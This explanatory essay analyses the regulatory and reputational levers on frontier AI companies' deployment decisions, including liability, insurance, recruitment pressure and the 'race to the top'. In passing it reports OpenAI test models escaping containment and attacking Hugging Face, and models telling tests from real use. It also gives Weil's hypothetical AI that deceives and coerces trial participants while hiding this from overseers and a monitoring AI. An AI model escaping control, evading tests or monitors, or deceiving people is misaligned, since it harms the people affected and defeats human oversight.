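# Influencing corporate decisions on AI deployment through regulatory and reputational levers

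## How an AI company decides to deploy a model, and what outsiders can press on

A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These frontier developers largely decide for themselves when to deploy a model, either by releasing it to customers or by using it for their own work (internal deployment). Internal deployment often starts before any release. When a company gets the decision wrong, most of the harm can fall on people who had no say, such as the owners of computers that a model breaks into.

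Outsiders can influence a company's decision to deploy a model through regulatory and reputational levers. Regulatory levers are backed by the state and include rules, fines, required audits, the power to block a release, and liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused). Reputational levers work through what staff, recruits, customers, investors, the press and the public think of the company. Whether either kind works depends on how the company makes the decision.

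### Who decides, and on what evidence

Many developers describe how they intend to make deployment decisions in a safety framework, a public statement of which capabilities call for which safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary.

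Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic normally decide whether to launch a model, and their companies gain from a launch. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel then judges the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of it afterwards. They must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for deployment relies heavily on the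 argument that rivals' models impose much of the risk anyway.

Some frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for its go/no-go rules, partly because its framework did not state who makes the decision. The framework scored zero on whether it names a person responsible for each risk.

The main evidence comes from evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, automated tests come first, with score levels set in advance. Experts then try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming), and outside evaluators may run longer tests. The company treats the scores as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The conclusion is still what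 OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic also produces a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why.

This evidence has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create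 a false sense of safety. It adds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on releases, and cites researchers who suspect that formal controls on internal use may be largely absent.

### The options between yes and no

A company that has doubts about a model can delay it, offer it to a few customers, keep it for internal use, or release it in stages. It can also withdraw a model after release, but only if the model runs on the company's own servers, because copies that others have downloaded can't be recalled.

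OpenAI used several of these options within a few weeks in 2026. In July, it disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It then found early signs that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework, and it slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

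According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a larger training run until August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its new safeguards were good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first, and defenders would get wider access later. Some of the new safeguards also applied inside the company, because a model that acts against instructions can do damage even when no customer is involved.

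All of these measures had drawbacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring OpenAI now requires when it trains its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing cost.

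### A simple rule for the decision

A short formula captures most of what is at stake. Suppose a launch brings the company a gain *b* and carries some chance of a harm of size *H*. Let *q* be the probability that the company's decision-makers assign to the harm, and *s* the share of the harm that the company itself would bear. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses launches if

*b* > *q* × *s* × *H*.

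Society as a whole should compare its own total gain, *B*, with the true probability *p* times the whole harm. It does better with the launch if

*B* > *p* × *H*.

The two comparisons can differ for two reasons. One is that *s* is less than 1, so part of the cost falls on other people. Economists call this an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because preventing it saves them little.

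The other reason is misjudgement, a false belief about how likely or how large a harm is. A company can misjudge a risk while caring a great deal about it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped into Hugging Face because, in the account its chief scientist gave and Constantin reported, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In the formula this is a *q* below *p*. (An error about the size of the harm has the same effect, and the formula leaves it out for simplicity.)

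An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A company would gain $1 billion by launching now, and society would gain $2 billion in total. But launching could also cause $500 billion in harm. The true probability of that harm is 1%, but the company believes it is 0.1% and would bear only 2% of the damage. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which exceeds its $2 billion gain, so the company ought to wait.

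| | Believed probability (*q*) | Share borne (*s*) | Company's expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrected | 0.1% | 2% | $0.01bn | Launch |
| True belief, same share | 1% | 2% | $0.1bn | Launch |
| Full liability, same false belief | 0.1% | 100% | $0.5bn | Launch |
| Both corrected | 1% | 100% | $5bn | Wait |

The company initially counts only one five-hundredth of the real expected cost. Its estimate would have to rise a hundredfold to match the $1 billion gain. Correcting its belief about the probability raises the estimate tenfold and full liability raises it fiftyfold, so neither is enough alone. But if one correction is complete, the other can be partial. With an accurate belief, the company waits once it bears more than 20% of the harm. With full liability, it waits once it believes the probability is above 0.2%, a fifth of the true value.

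With different numbers, one correction would be enough. If the company gained $0.3 billion from the launch, full liability alone would stop the launch. If it already bore 25% of the harm, a true belief alone would stop it.

The rule also covers options between a full launch and no launch. Suppose limited access keeps 60% of the gains and removes 90% of the risk. Society then gains $1.2 billion against an expected loss of $0.5 billion, which is better than either a full launch or no launch. With both errors uncorrected, the company still prefers the full launch, because it values the lost sales at $0.4 billion and the added safety at almost nothing. If both errors were corrected, it would choose limited access and expect a small profit.

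A harm of $500 billion is within the range that companies plan for. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rest of the model is cruder. Nobody knows *p*, and companies do not publish a *q*. Full liability is also unrealistic, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. It could even make a company too cautious. Society gains more from the launch than the company does, so a fully liable company would hold back a model whose expected harm was $1.5 billion, even though society would be better off with it. The model also assumes that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, call such a company an abstraction and a kind of worst case, because staff and investors also care what a product does to other people. In the formula, that concern works like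 a larger *s*.

### The levers, and who holds them

Every lever works by changing *b*, *q* or *s*, or else by taking away some of the company's freedom to choose.

| Who holds the lever | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | *s*, *q*, freedom to choose | Fines; required tests and audits; power to block a release |
| Courts | *s*, freedom to choose | Damages; orders to stop |
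| Insurers | *s*, *q* | Premiums that charge for a risk in advance, based on an outside estimate of it |
| Staff and recruits | *q*, *b* | Warnings from inside; refusal to build or to join |
| Customers | *b*, *s* | Safety terms in contracts; lost sales after an accident |
| Investors | *b* | The price of capital and the conditions on it |
| The press | *q*, *s* | Reports of flaws the company missed; damage to its name after a harm |

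Some of these affect either *b* or *s*, depending on when they happen. Customers who refuse to buy an untested model lower *b* at once, whether or not anything goes wrong. Customers who leave after an accident raise *s*, which deters a company only to the extent that it expects an accident. The gain *b* also depends on competitors, since a company loses more by waiting when a rival may launch first.

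Pressure on *q* requires people who can see the evidence. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy. It requires a full outside review only if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version, or if the trust asks for one. Outsiders often depend on a company's goodwill for information. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the Astra delay.

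Unlike the other levers, a power to block a release can work regardless of what the company believes or would have to pay. In the invented example, a regulator with that power could stop the launch on its own, as long as its estimate of the risk was better than the company's. Rules that require disclosure leave the decision with the company. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European Union law, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it still makes that judgement itself.

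Companies can also limit their own freedom, but they can later revise those limits. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of any model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, with Astra apparently near that level, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version of its policy in force since February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. OpenAI now wants some outside pressure, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it asks for government interventions that "shift incentives".

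People who want safer decisions disagree about which of these levers can move a company. One view is that persuasion can work, because executives and staff will act on good evidence and companies will compete for customers and recruits who prefer a careful developer. This view relies on *q* and *b*. A second view, which emphasizes *s* and the freedom to choose, is that companies will keep taking risks at other people's expense until the law makes them pay or stops them. A third view, fatalism, is that no outside pressure on companies will change the outcome that matters.

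## The view that companies can be persuaded and will compete on safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, is the best-known defender of this view. He argues that a company can draw its rivals towards safer practices by adopting them first and still succeeding in the market. He calls this a "race to the top". He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the aim is to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

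### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build and test their models and on how societies govern them, so a careful developer can lower it. He describes three ways one company's care could spread. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He concludes that such a company can make AI less dangerous overall than if it did not exist, even though it builds the technology itself.

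The most concrete mechanism is recruitment. According to Amodei, many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for a responsible practice he calls X. When these candidates accept an offer, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few do so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is decentralised and often implicit.

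In the decision rule from the previous section, this pressure lowers *b*, the company's gain from a launch. A developer that expects to lose good researchers over a careless launch has less to gain from it. Its executives do not have to believe anything new about the danger, or care about it.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which he described as the first of its kind. He said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why rivals wrote similar frameworks. But even CA23's critique of the company, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic has since dropped the policy's promise to pause.

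The recruiting mechanism could also mislead the companies it is meant to influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about X. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, though this pressure would weaken if rivals discovered the mistake.

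Amodei also claims that the race to the top can work from behind but works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his defence, he cites occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of them. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were in place.

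This claim about leaders matters because it gives a cautious company a reason to go faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The first race does not justify the second if even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, and if a company in second place could have much of the same influence on its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, saw a related problem there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with important precedents for safety and transparency, but argues that people who think their own company is the most likely to do good find it easier to justify compromises that keep it ahead.

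### Whether an unsafe system would find buyers

Another argument for optimism relies only on companies' self-interest. Society will not let anyone deploy a plainly dangerous system, so a company that hopes to profit from advanced AI must first make it safe. As models grow more capable, accidents and alarming demonstrations will draw in the press, legislators, security officials and the company's own staff. Their response may be clumsy, but it will be strong, and vague assurances will not satisfy them. If experts still disagree about whether a system is safe, the company may be unable to deploy it at all. Alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), rather than raw capability, would then limit what the company can deploy. Even an executive who cares only about beating rivals should therefore invest in alignment, and should start early, because current methods rely on people checking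 what a model does and will fail once its work becomes too complex for people to check.

Critics reply that markets reward only the safety problems that customers can see. A business can switch suppliers when a chatbot insults its clients, but it cannot tell that a model which behaves well in every test would do something disastrous in circumstances that have not yet come up. Askell and colleagues argue that markets encourage safe products when companies and buyers both know how safe the products are and buyers prefer the safer ones. But buyers cannot evaluate aviation software for themselves, and complex machine learning models pose the same difficulty. Buyers could learn from accidents, but that offers no protection if the first serious accident is irreversible.

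Some customers even dislike safeguards. In the October post that Constantin reported, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against the company. Here competition pushes towards weaker protection, although almost everybody recognises the danger.

The self-interest argument also assumes that someone has the power to refuse. Officials would have to listen to the right experts and have the legal means to act on their advice. Even if buyers refuse a model, the company can still use it for its own research. OpenAI's release of Astra only partly supports the argument, because the company itself judged whether its new safeguards were good enough.

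### What business customers would pay for

Companies that build products on an AI model have more reason than the general public to care about its flaws, because they lose money when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models mathematically how much their demand could influence a developer. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The AI lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

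The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes with the other firms for sales. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's training suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own would, but it benefits every firm.

A safer model spares each firm some accidents and training costs, so access is worth more to the firm, and the provider captures part of that extra value through the fee they negotiate. The provider therefore has a reason to spend on safety even though nobody holds it responsible for accidents. That reason gets stronger as the number of firms grows, because the same training by the provider raises what all of them will pay.

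Competition among the firms can help as well. A firm that cuts its accident costs also takes sales from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does. In Tsoy's equations, the firm's gain divided by the industry's gain comes to

(2 + *g* × (*m* − 2)) / (2 − *g*),

where *m* is the number of firms and *g*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a *g* of 0.5, a firm gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry. Competing firms therefore choose more safety than they would if they set out to maximise their joint profit. But competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, which leaves it less to gain from making each sale safer. For this reason, a more competitive market can end up with less safety overall.

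The provider may still spend too little on training, because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, they respond to each of the provider's improvements by doing less, and total safety stays the same. The provider raises total safety only if it spends so much that the firms stop training altogether.

These results give the race to the top only limited support, because the helpful competition is among the travel agencies, not AI developers. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers and some cost of switching between them, fees fall but safety spending does not change. The analysis also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows and whose costs fall mainly on the firms using the model. Helping someone make a biological weapon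 would meet neither condition.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Developers are also tempted to launch before their rivals, and customers may not be able to offset that temptation. Askell and colleagues examined this problem in 2019. They define responsible development as testing a system, assessing its effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it, all of which takes time and money. If the largest reward goes to the first company to finish, a company that cuts its safety work improves its chances, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. Once they have all done so, their positions in the race are roughly unchanged, but their products are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if all of them took care, yet each expects to do better by cutting its safety work.

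Askell and colleagues assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that this may be false for AI. Drug companies also value speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

A short comparison shows what would make cooperation more likely. Suppose a company believes with probability *t* that its rival will take care. It values the outcome at *W* if both take care, *X* if it alone takes care, *Y* if it alone cuts corners, and *Z* if both cut corners. Taking care is the better choice if

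*t* × *W* + (1 − *t*) × *X* > *t* × *Y* + (1 − *t*) × *Z*.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this comparison.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will take care | Raises *t* |
| Shared upside | More to gain if both take care | Raises *W* |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by taking care alone | Raises *X* |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by cutting corners alone | Lowers *Y* |
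| Shared downside | A worse result if both cut corners | Lowers *Z* |

Trust may not be enough by itself. In an invented example, let *W* be 8, *X* 0, *Y* 10 and *Z* 4. The company then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, even if it trusts the rival completely. Now suppose that recruits and customers shun careless companies, which lowers the payoffs from cutting corners, *Y* to 6 and *Z* to 2. Taking care becomes the better choice as soon as the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. So the race to the top only has to make caution profitable for a company that expects others to be cautious too, rather than in all circumstances.

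That expectation can build or collapse quickly, since each company's trust depends on the other's. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on safety research, open their work to scrutiny step by step, and reward high standards. Zarkesh saw such a step in November 2026, when OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how fast its base models were improving, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch". But in Zarkesh's account, Anthropic justifies its own speed partly by its distrust of other developers, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them.

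Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation, but very rapid progress in AI could leave time for only one such interaction. Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

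### Changing minds directly

Recruits and customers can influence even executives who do not believe the warnings. Direct persuasion tries to change what executives believe, through private argument, demonstrations or letters from staff. In the decision rule, an accurate warning raises *q*, the company's own estimate of the risk, towards the true value.

In the previous section's invented example, the company judged the risk correctly but launched anyway, because it would bear so little of the damage. Anyone trying to persuade its executives would also have to make them care about other people's losses.

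Arguments about future dangers persuaded few people while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. In June 2026, Amodei recalled that it had been hard to convince most companies and policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. Demonstrations of danger may be more persuasive. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

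The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with employee-like access. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to his proposals. This is some evidence that an accident at one company can influence others, though Amodei was worried about AI long before this one, and a favourable response commits a company to little.

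Staff have more leverage than most outsiders, because they see the evidence and the company needs them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They asked the US government, not their employers, to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories apparently doubted that persuading one company at a time would be enough.

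Such a letter can still make cooperation easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Askell and colleagues had similarly argued that companies may not begin to cooperate until each knows that the others share its concern.

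Outsiders can rarely tell whether private argument worked, because it leaves little evidence. Zarkesh's letter suggests one reason it might fail. Biases were hard to recognise because intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared them. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic's effect on the world while still working there, but saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

### What the view predicts

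If companies can be persuaded, some of them should adopt costly safety practices before any law requires it. Those practices should spread when recruits and customers start asking for them, even without legislation. An accident at one developer should also change decisions at other developers that face no claim for damages. People who think only legal compulsion works have no reason to expect any of this, and fatalists would expect the changes to be too small to matter.

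Anthropic voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators in September 2026, and its rivals' response could test Amodei's account of how practices spread. His account would gain support if they grant similar access because job candidates keep asking about it, and lose support if they wait until a law obliges them. The result may be hard to interpret, because a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

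The market version of the view also implies, less encouragingly, that developers will be quickest to fix the faults their customers complain about and slowest to deal with rare dangers no customer has yet seen.

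## The view that companies must be made to pay or be stopped

When Amodei offered outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, he pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up serving the company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts the firm approved before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

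These are analogies rather than evidence about AI evaluators, but the argument does not depend on bad faith. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that it has not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Such concern would have to be very strong to change a decision. In the first section's invented example, even a company that knew the true risk would wait only if it counted more than a fifth of the harm as its own.

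### When paying for harm gives the right incentive

Tort law, which lets victims sue whoever injured them, already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when such liability leads companies to take the right amount of care.

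The simplest case is strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose the company spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *H* has a probability *p*(*x*) that falls as *x* rises. Society wants the lowest possible total of

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

A company that must pay *H* after every accident faces the same total, so it will choose the right precautions out of self-interest. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the court only has to measure the harm and does not have to know which precautions the company should have taken.

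Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. This can also produce the right precautions if the court sets the standard correctly. But a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it will do too much of the dangerous activity. With AI, the launch is itself the dangerous activity. According to Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current American law does not count declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. Negligence suits may therefore improve the testing before a launch, but they will rarely challenge the decision to launch.

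Both rules weaken when the company cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who has no more to fear than if the harm were $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The incentive also weakens when victims do not sue, which may happen because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

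With these two problems, the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *r* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *A* is the company's assets, *r* is the chance that victims sue, and min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. (Shavell writes *q* for the chance of a suit, but *q* already stands for the company's believed probability of harm.) The share of the harm that the company bears, *s*, is then *r* × min(*H*, *A*) / *H*.

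Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $150 million would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so society should want the company to buy them.

| The company's position | What the safeguards save it | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims always sue, and it can pay in full | $500m | Yes |
| Victims sue half the time, and it can pay in full | $250m | Yes |
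| Victims always sue, but it has only $20bn | $100m | No |
| Victims sue half the time, and it has only $20bn | $50m | No |

Courts can make up for victims who don't sue by raising the damages for those who do. If victims sue half the time, doubling the award restores the company's full incentive to prevent harm. But raising damages doesn't help when the company has no money left to pay them, and catastrophic harm from AI could exceed the assets of even a very large company.

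### Rules in advance, and what regulators don't know

A safety rule avoids both problems, because the company has to comply before anything goes wrong. Its weakness is that the regulator may not know how dangerous each company is. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for all. That standard makes the safer companies take more care than they should and lets the more dangerous ones take too little.

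In this model it is usually best to use both liability and regulation. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits will push the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies' assets are small enough, or lawsuits by victims rare enough, liability adds nothing and society must rely on regulation alone. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative costs and concludes that society is right to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

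Frontier AI is an awkward case for this theory because the potential harm may far exceed a developer's assets, which favours regulation, but developers also understand their models better than any official does, which favours liability. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, stress the second point. They note that the European Union's original 2021 proposal for an AI law ran to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model". They also describe how American nuclear regulators began in 1962 to accept only "proven reactor concepts", which helped to lock the industry into a design that even experts of the time did not consider the most promising. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. In their view, even liability can be strong enough to discourage useful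 innovation.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave lawsuits a supporting role, mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He thinks rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Companies have a reason to look for new methods if they must pay for every harm, but not if they only have to meet a standard. If AI brings benefits that developers can't capture, he would rather subsidise those benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for the risks.

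### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts in which to sue it. He proposes that courts charge for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

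He imagines an AI system that manages a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. But the court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

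American law does not currently allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough, and that state courts have the power to change the doctrine, but he thinks legislation is the more likely route. With legislation, companies would also know about the liability in advance, so the prospect of paying it could affect their decisions.

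Another objection is that no jury could estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil concedes that this is hard, but argues that regulators have the same problem whenever they decide how strict a rule should be, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed. This reply is partly right, but a regulator that misjudges a risk can revise its rule, whereas one jury's error could cost a company billions. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that harms that reliably indicate a larger danger might be hard to find, and that companies would receive only a noisy signal about what to fix. Trout would prefer the government to act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees that reflect their risk, and spend the money on research to reduce it.

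The most serious difficulty is that the proposal depends on small accidents coming before large ones. If a developer thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of ever facing a lawsuit like the clinical trial case, it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil admits that liability works badly when companies expect few of these early accidents. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil told a reader who raised a similar worry that the size of an award should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

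Lawsuits can't address some harms. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn from it, which leads OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold Meta responsible for what OpenAI did. Liability may even cause harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "actively perverse" in some respects, and is especially troubled because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger also creates evidence for future plaintiffs.

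### Insurers as private regulators

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither get affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy.

Whether compulsory insurance makes anyone safer depends on how well the insurer can check the company's precautions. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can check how often the company inspects the plant and how well it trains the operators, it can charge less for good practice, and the company will take proper care. Otherwise, the company may take less care than it would without insurance, since its own $200 million is no longer at risk. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

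Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Insurers can tie premiums to each customer's risk, make customers pay part of every loss, inspect them, and refuse to cover careless ones. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

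Insurers have most to contribute where other incentives are weakest. Trout concludes that these incentives are weakest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish such accidents and people are worst at judging them. Frontier AI fits this description well. Developers are racing for market share, have to pay for safety research that also benefits their rivals, and are often run by overconfident founders. All of them would suffer if one company had an accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

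Trout does not expect the market to provide this insurance on its own. Insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks, and Shavell explains why developers may not want the coverage anyway. Someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of harm spends 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. A company that cares only about its average profit will therefore never buy the policy voluntarily.

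Trout wants a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophe and encourages them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. A developer could not satisfy the law by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout thinks a broad requirement covering many companies and routine losses would be worse.

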